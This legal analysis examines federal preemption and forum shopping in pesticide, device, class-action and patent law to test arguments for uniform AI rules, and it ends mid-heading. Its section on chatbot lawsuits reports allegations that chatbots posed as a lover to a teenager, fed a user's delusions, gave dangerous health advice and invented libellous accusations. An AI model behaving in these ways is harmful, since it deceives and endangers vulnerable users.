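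Pesticide law comes closest to what supporters of uniform AI rules want, because the preemption clause of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act is headed "Uniformity". The Act requires a manufacturer to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), get the label approved and use that label. States may regulate the sale and use of a pesticide more strictly than the EPA does, but they may not impose "any requirements for labeling or packaging in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

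The Supreme Court first considered how this clause applied to injury suits in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005). According to the Court's opinion, 29 Texas peanut farmers alleged that a new weedkiller called Strongarm had severely damaged their crops in the 2000 season. Dow expected them to sue in state court, so it sued them first in a federal court in Texas, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* brief, which supported Dow on preemption. The federal trial judge ruled that the statute barred most of the farmers' claims.

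The Supreme Court set that ruling aside. It held that the clause allowed state duties "equivalent to, and fully consistent with" the federal ban on misbranding, as quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen. A pesticide is misbranded if its label is false or lacks a warning needed to protect health. The EPA had approved Strongarm's label without checking the claim that the product suited all land where peanuts grow, so the farmers were not asking a jury to overrule the agency on that point.

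Courts then disagreed about what *Bates* meant for Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller. The EPA has consistently concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's long-standing active ingredient, is not likely to cause cancer in people, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as a probable carcinogen in 2015. About a dozen juries have found that Roundup caused a plaintiff's cancer, according to law professor Michael Herz's essay *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

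Most courts let the warning claims go ahead, but in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania held that the statute barred them. In 2025 a Pennsylvania state appeals court held that it did not, and upheld a $175 million verdict. For a time, a Pennsylvanian with cancer could win a failure-to-warn claim in state court and lose the same claim in federal court. The Court had condemned that situation in Erie, and here it came from two readings of a clause that Congress enacted in 1972 to secure uniformity.

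John Durnell's case ended the disagreement. He had used Roundup for about twenty years when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and he sued Monsanto in a Missouri state court in 2019. A jury awarded him $1.25 million for Monsanto's failure to warn of a cancer risk, and the state appeals court upheld the award. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh treated the EPA-approved label as the federal requirement, because Monsanto had to use it and could not change it without the agency's permission. A cancer warning would have been an addition. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, sets out how he dealt with Durnell's main arguments:

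- Durnell said that Missouri and the federal statute both simply required adequate warnings. Kavanaugh thought this too general, since it ignored the EPA's specific decisions about this product.
- The statute provides that registration is no defence to an offence under it. Kavanaugh read this as preserving the EPA's power to enforce the statute, with no bearing on state injury suits.
- Durnell warned that an agency can fall behind the science. Kavanaugh answered that manufacturers must report new risks, that the EPA can monitor products and that citizens can petition it.

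Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She thought the requirement was the ban on misbranding, and that the EPA's approval was only its judgment that a label complied. If that judgment was wrong, a state jury could say so without adding to federal law. She also asked why the Court in *Bates* had sent the farmers' case back for a comparison of state and federal duties if the EPA's approval settled the matter.

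Jackson has a point about *Bates*, but the EPA had never examined the disputed statement about peanuts in that case, whereas it had studied glyphosate and cancer for decades. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the ruling as covering health warnings that the EPA had found unnecessary after assessing the data.

Monsanto had already settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, and Herz counted about 65,000 state suits and 4,000 federal ones still pending in July 2026. Those plaintiffs can no longer use the argument that had worked best, but they can still argue that Roundup was defective in some other way.

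### One expert judgment or many juries

The best argument for a single federal rule in these cases is that an agency weighs a product's risks and benefits for everyone who might use it, while a jury sees one badly injured person. As Scalia wrote in *Riegel*, "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court." In his *Wyeth* dissent, Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of Mustargen, a cancer drug that is a form of mustard gas, which the FDA allows doctors to inject directly into a vein. He found it odd that a Vermont jury could demand more caution with an anti-nausea drug than the FDA demanded with Mustargen.

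The Vermont jury's decision would also have affected patients elsewhere. Bayer's *Post Durnell Argument Statements*, issued on behalf of its subsidiary Monsanto, warned of "a patchwork of 50 different warning labels". Such a patchwork seems unlikely, because a verdict orders payment, not the wording of a label. A company worried about juries would more probably put the most cautious label on every package. People in the other forty-nine states would then read a warning that one state's jury had in effect chosen, and some might avoid a product that would have helped them. Justice Stephen Breyer, who voted for Levine, mentioned a related worry that liability can raise prices until sick people cannot get the drugs they need.

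These problems do not depend on forum shopping. Even if every injured person had to sue in their home state, under its law, juries could still second-guess the FDA and companies could still respond by warning too much. A supporter of uniform AI rules who relies on these cases is therefore making a different, and probably better, argument than the one about Erie.

Defenders of injury suits reply first that the suits bring out information. Stevens noted in *Wyeth* that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their own products, especially once new risks appeared after approval. Lawsuits give companies a reason to disclose those risks and injured people a reason to come forward. Alito's own account supports this. He reported that malpractice suits over the push method of giving Phenergan led an FDA official to raise concerns about it in 1975.

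The history of medical devices is harder to interpret. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that about 2.2 million American women used in the early 1970s, had been linked to 16 deaths by mid-1975. More than 500 lawsuits were under way by early 1976, the year Congress passed the device statute. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter in *Riegel*, inferred that Congress knew about such suits and showed no wish to end them. Scalia reported a common view that the disaster had shown injury law could not manage dangerous devices. Both can be right, since lawsuits may expose a hazard only after it has hurt many people.

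The information argument is strongest when the agency has not looked closely at a risk. The Vermont trial judge found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given more than "passing attention" to the choice between IV push and IV drip. Alito disputed this at length, citing warnings the agency had ordered and studies it had read, which suggests he thought the finding was important. The argument is weaker for Roundup, because scientists and regulators had publicly debated its cancer risk for years.

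Federal safety regulation, however careful, does not compensate people who are injured. Congress created no federal damages claim for people injured by drugs, and Stevens inferred that it expected state law to provide one. In *Riegel*, Ginsburg found it hard to believe that Congress would take that remedy away from patients with approved devices without saying so. The majority answered that the statute's text had taken it away.

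A national safety rule does not have to leave injured people uncompensated. Herz mentions a bill that would give people harmed by glyphosate a federal right to sue, and Congress could create a similar right for people harmed by AI. Without such a remedy, premise 5 of the argument for uniform rules, that ending the differences between state laws is worth what is lost, holds only if uniformity is worth making injured people bear costs that a manufacturer or its insurer might have paid.

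### What an agency had decided beforehand

The five cases look less erratic once the agency's earlier decision stands next to the result.

| Case | The agency's earlier decision | Could the maker add a warning alone? | Could the injured person sue over the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bates* (2005) | EPA approved the label without checking the disputed claim | No | Yes, if state and federal duties matched |
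| *Riegel* (2008) | FDA approved this device's design and label | No | No |
| *Wyeth* (2009) | FDA approved the label | Yes | Yes |
| *Mensing* (2011) | FDA rules tied the label to the brand-name drug's | No | No |
| *Durnell* (2026) | EPA approved the label and found no cancer warning necessary | No | No |

Whenever the Court enforced a federal ceiling, a federal body had already set or approved something specific that the manufacturer was not free to depart from. Approval alone did not protect Wyeth. In *Mensing*, the manufacturers did not have to show that the FDA had considered and refused the stronger warning. This suggests that a federal decision may displace state law even if the agency gave the question fairly little thought, as long as the decision binds the company.

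Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Durnell* will apply. Dechert, a law firm, expects the reasoning to extend to non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which are governed by statutes with similar clauses. Herz thinks the decision depends on one provision of one statute and contains no general view of preemption. But even on Dechert's broader reading, a court would need both a federal preemption clause and a federal requirement that the state duty departs from before it could find the state duty preempted.

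Congress could bar state AI rules without having anyone review a model. It took a similar approach when it deregulated airlines in 1978, barring states from regulating fares and routes so that no government would set them. But supporters of such an AI law could not use the best argument from *Riegel* and *Durnell*, that juries should not overrule an expert body that has studied the product, because no expert body would have studied the model.

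As of December 2026, the United States has nothing like premarket approval or pesticide registration for general-purpose AI models. No federal agency has to find a chatbot reasonably safe before its release, and none approves its warnings. Government researchers have tested some models under voluntary agreements, but those tests do not require the developer to keep the tested design. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices by AI companies, as it can against most businesses. That general duty resembles the across-the-board labelling and manufacturing rules in *Lohr*, which the Court thought too generic to displace an injury claim.

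Medical software is a partial exception because the FDA treats some AI programs, such as those that look for disease in scans, as medical devices. It has cleared most of them as equivalent to older products, so *Lohr* is usually the closer precedent. An AI device with full premarket approval would have the same protection as Medtronic's catheter.

That kind of approval would be difficult to extend to a general chatbot. Medtronic had to keep making the catheter that the FDA had reviewed, while AI developers change their models often and a single model answers millions of different questions. An agency might instead approve particular safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Under *Riegel*'s reasoning, a preemption clause modelled on the device statute would then stop a jury from demanding different safeguards against that danger. The clause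 would not obviously stop a claim by the woman who damaged her lungs after asking which cleaning products she could mix, because no agency would have considered what the chatbot should have told her.

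## Class actions and patents: what happened when Congress made the court or the law uniform

Premise 4 of the argument for uniform rules is that a single federal rule would end the forum shopping that differing state rules cause. Class actions and patents come close to testing this premise, and lawyers kept shopping for courts in both areas. In the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, Congress moved many large class actions from state to federal court but left the states' laws as they were. A single federal statute governs patents, only federal courts can hear infringement suits, and since 1982 one appeals court, the Federal Circuit, has heard the appeals.

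### The cases Congress moved

Before 2005, a lawyer with a nationwide class action could usually keep it in state court. Federal courts had diversity jurisdiction only if every named plaintiff came from a different state from every defendant, so the lawyer could prevent it by adding one local dealer as a defendant. Many federal courts also required each class member's claim to exceed $75,000, which excluded most consumer cases, however large the total.

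Businesses complained that lawyers took national cases to a few county courts known for favouring plaintiffs. Klerman and Reilly (2016), in *Forum Selling*, call these places "magnet jurisdictions" and cite Madison County, Illinois, as an example. In 2003 a judge there ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion to Illinois buyers of "light" cigarettes. The state's supreme court threw out the award two years later, but a defendant facing such a sum has good reason to settle before any appeal. Congress also objected that some state judges were imposing their view of the law on people in other states.

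Under the 2005 Act, a federal court can hear a class action if the class has at least 100 members, their claims total more than $5 million, and at least one member is a citizen of a different state from at least one defendant (minimal diversity). Any defendant can remove such a case to federal court, even from a state court in its home state. For example, a California AI developer sued by one Texan in California state court must stay there, but it could remove a nationwide class action. The Act makes exceptions for mainly local disputes, such as cases where both the main defendants and at least two-thirds of the class are citizens of the state where the case began.

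The Act contains no rule on which state's law governs the claims. Federal judges therefore use the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit, as Klaxon requires. Senator Jeff Bingaman proposed an amendment to stop them from refusing to approve a class because several states' laws applied, but the Senate rejected it.

Federal judges had often refused to approve nationwide class actions because the claims came under the laws of many states. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected one by owners of Ford Explorers and Firestone tyres because a single trial could not manage all the claims. A more willing state judge might have approved the same class. Moving a case to federal court could therefore decide the outcome in practice, even though state law still governed.

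The Act also helped some plaintiffs shop for a federal court. The clinic in Shady Grove, for example, relied on the Act to bring its class action there.

Other plaintiffs tried to stay below the thresholds. Greg Knowles sued an insurer in an Arkansas county court and promised to seek less than $5 million for the class. In Standard Fire v. Knowles (2013), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he could not bind people he did not yet represent, so his promise did not keep the case out of federal court. But in 2010 the appeals court in Chicago let people who blamed a drug for their injuries stay in an Illinois state court, because they had split themselves into suits of fewer than 100 plaintiffs each and so fell outside the Act's provision on mass injury suits.

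### Who went to federal court

A committee of the federal judiciary asked the Federal Judicial Center to study the Act's effect. For that study, *The Impact of the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005*, Lee and Willging (2008) searched the records of 88 of the 94 federal districts for class actions begun between July 2001 and June 2007. They found about 21,000 after removing duplicate and overlapping suits. The Act directly affected only the suits based on diversity jurisdiction.

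| Diversity class actions, monthly average | July 2001 to January 2005 | March 2005 to June 2006 | July 2006 to June 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in federal court by plaintiffs | 11.9 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| Removed from state court by defendants | 17.2 | 25.1 | 18.1 |

Plaintiffs' filings had been flat before the Act and then tripled, so the Act very probably caused most of the rise. Filings of class actions under federal law, which the Act did not directly affect, rose by only about 37 percent over the same periods.

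Congress had made it easier for defendants to remove cases to federal court, yet by 2007 defendants were removing about as many as before. Plaintiffs were filing in federal court themselves. One plausible reason is that a lawyer who expects removal would rather choose the federal court than end up in the one nearest the state courthouse. If so, some plaintiffs replaced vertical forum shopping, between state and federal courts, with horizontal forum shopping among federal districts.

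The filing figures cannot confirm that motive. The increase reached eleven of the twelve regional circuits. In the federal district that covers Madison County, direct filings at least doubled after the Act, but removals rose only slightly. Lawyers may have given up on the county court, but Lee and Willging had no comparable data from state courts. In California, the only state with figures, lawyers were still filing class actions in substantial numbers.

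A later phase of the research covered how federal courts handled these cases. Its baseline was a sample of 231 cases from the two years before the Act (Kaufman and Weintraub, 2009, *FJC's Study of Diversity Jurisdiction Class Actions*).

Most of the growth came from contract and consumer cases. Personal injury class actions fell from 7.3 to 6.25 a month, a difference that could be due to chance. Lawsuits over chatbot injuries would probably follow the same pattern, because how people use a chatbot and what harm they suffer vary from person to person, and courts seldom let such claims proceed as a class.

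### One patent law and a favourite courthouse

Patent owners chose their courts long before the Federal Circuit existed. *Forum Crowding* (Narechania, Kisch and Scoville, 2024) reports that the first federal trial court decision to use the phrase "forum shopping" came in a 1952 patent dispute. Helene Curtis had sued in New York, and Procter & Gamble preferred Texas. The regional appeals courts all applied the same patent statute then, but some were much more willing than others to invalidate patents. Congress created the Federal Circuit largely to end such differences.

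A federal AI statute would start out much like patent law before 1982, with several appeals courts interpreting the same text. State courts would probably interpret it too, as they did the pesticide statute in the Roundup cases.

According to *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* (Gugliuzza and Anderson, 2025), lawyers began to look for trial courts with procedural advantages once patent law had a single appeals court. They found one in Marshall, a town of 23,000 people in the Eastern District of Texas. T. John Ward became a judge there in 1999 and later said that he had "sought out patent cases". Plaintiffs filed 32 patent suits in the district in 2002 and more than 2,500 in 2015, nearly half the national total. Ward's successor, Rodney Gilstrap, received 1,686 of the 2015 cases.

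The law on infringement was the same in Marshall as in San Francisco, but plaintiffs could choose their judge by filing in Marshall. Federal courts normally assign cases at random among a district's judges. The Eastern District assigned them by the division where the plaintiff filed, which plaintiffs picked from a drop-down menu. For years, every patent case filed in Marshall went to Gilstrap.

Plaintiffs also got a fast schedule. Ward allowed nine months for discovery, the period when each side must hand over evidence, while the Northern District of California allowed eighteen. Defendants had little chance of avoiding a trial through summary judgment, a ruling for one side when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. In patent cases, they had to ask permission by letter before they could request it.

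Klerman and Reilly calculate that summary judgments amounted to 0.8 percent of the patent cases resolved in the district between 2000 and mid-2015, compared with 3.7 percent elsewhere. Some of that gap may exist because many plaintiffs sued there hoping for a quick settlement. But the district's judges also granted a smaller share of requests for summary judgment, 26 percent in one study compared with 45 percent in the Northern District of California. Patent owners who reached a jury in the district won 72 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent nationally.

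More than 80 percent of patent suits settle. Most plaintiffs in the Eastern District were firms that make no products and exist to enforce patents. Gugliuzza and Anderson say the usual strategy is to sue, spend as little as possible and settle, often for less than a full defence would cost. The prospect of a quick and expensive trial makes a defendant willing to pay more. Samsung, which patent owners often sued there, built an ice rink across the street from the Marshall courthouse, apparently to please future jurors.

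Klerman and Reilly call this behaviour by courts forum selling. Some judges want more of a certain kind of case, for prestige or to help the local economy, and can attract such cases by favouring the side that chooses the court. Others attribute the district's popularity to juries that respect property rights, or to an uncrowded docket. Both may well have attracted plaintiffs, but neither explains why the judges required permission letters only in patent cases.

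### From Marshall to Waco and back

Patent owners had so much choice because the Federal Circuit, from 1990, interpreted the rules on venue (where a case may be heard) as letting them sue a large company in practically any federal district. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *TC Heartland LLC v. Kraft Foods Group Brands LLC* (2017). Kraft had sued an Indiana company in Delaware over flavourings for water, although the company sent only about 2 percent of its sales of those products there. The justices held that, in patent cases, an American company resides only in its state of incorporation, so a patent owner can sue it only there or where it has infringed the patent and has a regular and established place of business. Apple later closed its two stores in the Eastern District of Texas.

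The Eastern District of Texas's share of patent suits fell to 11.8 percent in the first half of 2018, behind Delaware's 19.9 percent, according to Managing IP's *Half-year data reveals how far Eastern District of Texas has fallen* (2018). But that year Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only federal judge in Waco, in the Western District of Texas. Almost every major technology company has an office in Austin, in the same district, so the new venue rule did little to stop patent owners from suing them there. Albright advertised for patent cases, and by 2021 the Western District had almost a quarter of the national total, nearly all of it in his court.

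In 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that Waco's patent cases be randomly assigned among a dozen judges. Albright received 124 new patent cases in 2024, down from more than 700 in 2022, according to Curriden's *Judge Gilstrap Again the King of Patent Litigation* (2025). Gilstrap received 795. Random assignment had ended judge shopping in Waco, but plaintiffs could still go to Marshall. Albright announced in April 2026 that he would step down, as Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) reported.

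The Eastern District of Texas received 27.7 percent of patent suits in 2025, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*. In the third quarter of 2026 it received 400 of 1,166, or 34.3 percent. Delaware was next with 156, followed by the Western District of Texas with 76, New Jersey with 62 and the Northern District of Illinois with 58. One campaign over firearm triggers accounted for 99 of the 1,166 suits, but the Eastern District's share would still be about a third without it. Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026) notes that companies with significant operations in the district can still be sued there.

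Plaintiffs may also be avoiding Delaware because of a procedural rule. In April 2022 a federal judge there ordered parties to disclose outside funding for their lawsuits. Delaware's share of patent cases fell from 22.2 percent in 2017–2020 to 11.1 percent in 2025. Unified Patents, which challenges patents and campaigns for disclosure, links the fall to the order. That is plausible, but the share may also have fallen because TC Heartland had sent extra cases to Delaware in the earlier period and East Texas was regaining cases in the later one.

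Patent law therefore counts against premise 4 as it stands. A uniform statute and a single appeals court removed one reason to shop, but plaintiffs then chose courts for their judges, juries and schedules. Differences in these can be as objectionable as differences in law under the two conditions drawn from Hanna, because they influence where plaintiffs sue and expose similar defendants to different risks.

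Patent owners, however, had an unusually wide choice of where to sue, since a product sold nationwide can infringe a patent in every district. A person injured by a chatbot can usually sue only where the injury happened or where the developer is at home, so a federal duty of care for AI would be less likely than patent law to draw individual injury suits to one town.

### An 18-year limit for small aircraft

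The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 was much narrower. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed the cost of injury suits, including suits over very old aircraft. Congress barred most such suits once 18 years had passed since the aircraft's first delivery. The limit covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not on a scheduled passenger flight. A new part starts its own 18-year period.

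Such a law is called a statute of repose. The time limit runs from the product's delivery, so a claim can expire before the accident happens. The limit binds state and federal courts and overrides any state law that would allow a later suit. States may set shorter limits, and their law still determines what counts as a defect and how much an injured person can recover. Congress made exceptions, including for claims by people on the ground and claims against manufacturers that had concealed safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration.

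If a pilot dies in a 25-year-old aircraft because of a fault in its original design, his widow cannot save her claim against the manufacturer by suing in a state with a longer time limit, as the Ferenses did in Mississippi. If the aircraft was ten years old, she can still look for the state with the most favourable law. The Act supports premise 4, but only on whether an aircraft is too old for its manufacturer to be sued.

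Even on that question, courts have had to decide what restarts the time limit for suing. In 2000 the federal appeals court for the western states treated a helicopter's flight manual as a part of the aircraft, so a recent change to a warning in the manual could allow a claim that would otherwise be too late. A similar limit for AI would raise this problem constantly, because developers update their models often.

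Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986, resumed production after the Act. But people injured by design faults in older aircraft lost their claims against the manufacturer. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) finds that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area, and the aviation statute fits that pattern.

### Remedies short of full preemption

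Congress or the states could reduce forum shopping over AI injuries without replacing all the states' rules. The main options address different kinds of forum shopping.

| Remedy | Effect on vertical forum shopping | Effect on horizontal forum shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Wider federal jurisdiction | Defendants can escape a favoured state court, but plaintiffs can also seek out federal procedure | Little, since state laws still differ |
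| Stricter federal venue rules | None | Fewer federal districts to choose from |
| A federal choice-of-law rule for all courts | State and federal courts keep applying the same state's law | No gain from seeking another state's law |
| A federal time limit for all courts | Ends it for claims past the limit | Ends it for claims past the limit |
| A uniform state act | Little, since federal courts already follow state law | Shrinks as more states adopt the same text |

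These measures would have different effects on the woman whose lungs were damaged after she followed a chatbot's advice. Suppose her claim has expired in State A, where she lives, but not in State B, the developer's home. Wider federal jurisdiction would change nothing, because a federal court in State B would apply State B's time limit. A federal venue rule could keep her out of that court, but she could still sue in State B's state court. A federal choice-of-law rule that covered time limits would give her the same answer everywhere, as would a single federal deadline that neither state could change.

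Venue rules also leave plaintiffs free to choose among judges within a district. Gugliuzza and Anderson recommend a federal law requiring every district to assign cases at random among several judges. The move from Waco back to Marshall suggests that the requirement should be national, since a reform in one district can send plaintiffs to another.

In 1982 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, approved a model statute on time limits that generally applies the limit of the state whose law governs the claim. If Mississippi had adopted it, the Ferenses would have had no reason to sue there, because its courts would ordinarily have applied Pennsylvania's two-year limit to their injury claims. Only a handful of states have adopted the statute, and any state can amend a uniform act or interpret it differently from the others.

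None of the first four remedies would affect State A's chatbot warning law, which applies in every court. A uniform state act could give developers one warning to use everywhere, if enough states agreed on its terms.

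## Lawsuits over chatbot harm: what the choice of court changes

Since 2024, there have been real cases like that of the invented woman who damaged her lungs after asking a chatbot about cleaning products. The people harmed and their families sue mostly under state injury and consumer law, because Congress has passed no statute on what a chatbot's developer owes its users. Premise 3 of the argument for uniform rules is that differing state AI rules make outcomes depend on the court. If this effect exists, it should appear in these suits.

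### Two teenagers, two courts

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the Californian company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. She also sued its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had started using the app at 14 and took his own life ten months later. Garcia alleged that the chatbot had passed itself off to him as a real person and a lover.

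The company argued that strict product liability could not apply to a chatbot because software is not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes even if nobody was careless. Judge Anne Conway rejected the argument on 21 May 2025, treating the app as a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app" (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Her holding does not cover claims about the ideas or expressions within the app.

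Judges may find the distinction between an app's features and its expression hard to apply. A missing age check is a feature and a single cruel reply is expression, but a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes could be either.

The company also invoked the First Amendment. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary by FIRE, a free-speech group that thought her analysis cursory. LegalReader reported that she did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

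A judge ruling at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, as The Dispatch explained, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused the death. She refused to allow an immediate appeal. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, and no jury or higher court tested the ruling. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* still treats the product question as open. Because Erie applied, Conway was only predicting how Florida's supreme court would decide the question, and Florida's state judges may disagree.

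Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They filed in state court in San Francisco, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They had almost no opportunity to forum shop. The Raines are Californians and OpenAI has its head office in San Francisco, so they could not have used diversity jurisdiction to get into federal court, and no other state had much connection to the dispute.

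### Why so many suits are in San Francisco

Plaintiffs from much further away have since sued in the same city. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida man's suit in a California state court. He says that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is suing in San Francisco over his son's death (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026)). Michigan Public (2026) reported seven suits in federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account and failed to tell the authorities.

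| Who is suing | Where the harm happened | First court |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia | Florida | Federal, Florida |
| The Raines | California | State, California |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams | Connecticut | State, California |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg | Connecticut | Federal, California |
| Tumbler Ridge families | British Columbia | Federal, California |
| State of Florida | Florida | State, Florida |

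At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the California state cases against OpenAI to proceed together. There were 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), but 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). They came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The motion for coordination, summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discussed eight of the cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

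By July there were about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Four more followed in San Francisco on 14 October.

The California cases have not yet settled whether ChatGPT is a product. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put challenges to the plaintiffs' pleadings on hold. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If California and Florida decide the question differently, a plaintiff who cannot prove carelessness will have a strong reason to sue in the state that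 treats ChatGPT as a product.

The pattern of filings so far is consistent with horizontal forum shopping, between states, but doesn't prove it. The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the Garcia ruling would encourage more suits. More came, but plaintiffs suing OpenAI filed mainly in California, even though the Garcia ruling came from Florida and no California judge had given plaintiffs a comparable win. There are ordinary reasons to sue in California. Its courts certainly have power over OpenAI, and after Bristol-Myers Squibb a developer's home state is one of the few places where injured people from many states can sue it together. Plaintiffs in one coordinated proceeding can also share the cost of obtaining the company's documents.

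### When a developer can move the case

A developer sued in its home state's courts can rarely move the case to federal court, but the law firm Proskauer describes a way round this called snap removal. The U.S. Code's bar on removal by home-state defendants refers to those "properly joined and served", so some federal courts let a company remove the case before the plaintiff has delivered the papers to the local defendant. Defence lawyers set up alerts for new filings and keep the removal papers ready so that they can act in time.

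A developer sued outside its home state has more room to move the case to federal court, but the attempt can still fail. In 2023 Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for libel in a Georgia state court after ChatGPT made up accusations against him. OpenAI removed the case to federal court, where its citizenship became an issue. The defendant was a limited liability company, which counts as a citizen of every state where any of its members is a citizen, and the same rule applies to members that are also limited liability companies (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Minor Third-Order-Procedure Decision in Walters v. OpenAI Large Libel Models Lawsuit*). OpenAI would not disclose all of its members, so it withdrew the removal and returned to the Georgia court, where it won in 2025.

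A company suing Google in Minnesota over allegedly defamatory AI answers sent it a letter claiming more than $24 million in damages, which gave Google notice that the case qualified for federal court. In January 2026, a judge held that Google had then waited too long to move the case there (Mealey's, in *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026)).

The fullest dispute over removal so far arose after Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on the state's behalf in Highlands County in June 2026, under state consumer law and common law. OpenAI could not rely on diversity jurisdiction, because a state is not a citizen of any state. It argued instead that the suit raised a federal question, because the complaint accused it of breaking a federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Florida replied that it cited the alleged breaches only to show a violation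 of state law, and asked for its legal costs (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)).

Florida won, and its suit against OpenAI went back to state court. Mealey's reports in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) that the federal judge found no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rest on a breach of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply. Complete preemption is a rare doctrine under which Congress has taken over a subject so fully that any claim about it counts as federal. Ordinary preemption is only a defence, and a defence does not get a case into federal court. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a statute overriding state AI rules would therefore often leave developers arguing about its meaning before state judges. This bears on premise 4, that one federal rule would end the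 differences.

On 14 October 2026 eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they shared lawyers and used long identical passages. Five sued in the county of their state capital, while Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia chose other counties, as Florida had done. Those states may have had good local reasons, but patent owners showed in Marshall how much plaintiffs can gain by choosing their judge, even when the law is the same.

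OpenAI does not always prefer federal court. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her son's delusions. About three weeks later Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court there. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause Lyons's case, arguing that the state case involved the same issues.

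In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a family's suit against OpenAI proceed and rejected the company's complaint of forum shopping, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that ChatGPT might have contributed to only one of the two deaths, and that OpenAI might have known of only one of the two risks. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that both estates rely on the same causes of action, including California's Unfair Competition Law.

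### The outsider's extra court

The two Connecticut estates show that out-of-state parties still have part of the privilege that Justice Louis Brandeis condemned in Erie. The Raines could sue only in California's state courts, but a Connecticut estate with a claim against the same company can sue there or in the nearby federal court.

Since Erie, federal courts have applied state law to state-law claims instead of their own general common law. The remaining differences are procedural, but some can help a plaintiff. In California's courts, nine of twelve jurors can return a civil verdict, while a federal jury must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. A plaintiff with a strong case on damages but a doubtful one on causation might well prefer the state court for that reason.

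The plaintiff alone makes the initial choice of which state to sue in, and that choice can still change which state's law applies. A developer may ask the court to transfer the case or decline to hear it, but under Van Dusen, a transfer at the developer's request would not change the governing state law.

### Choosing the court by contract

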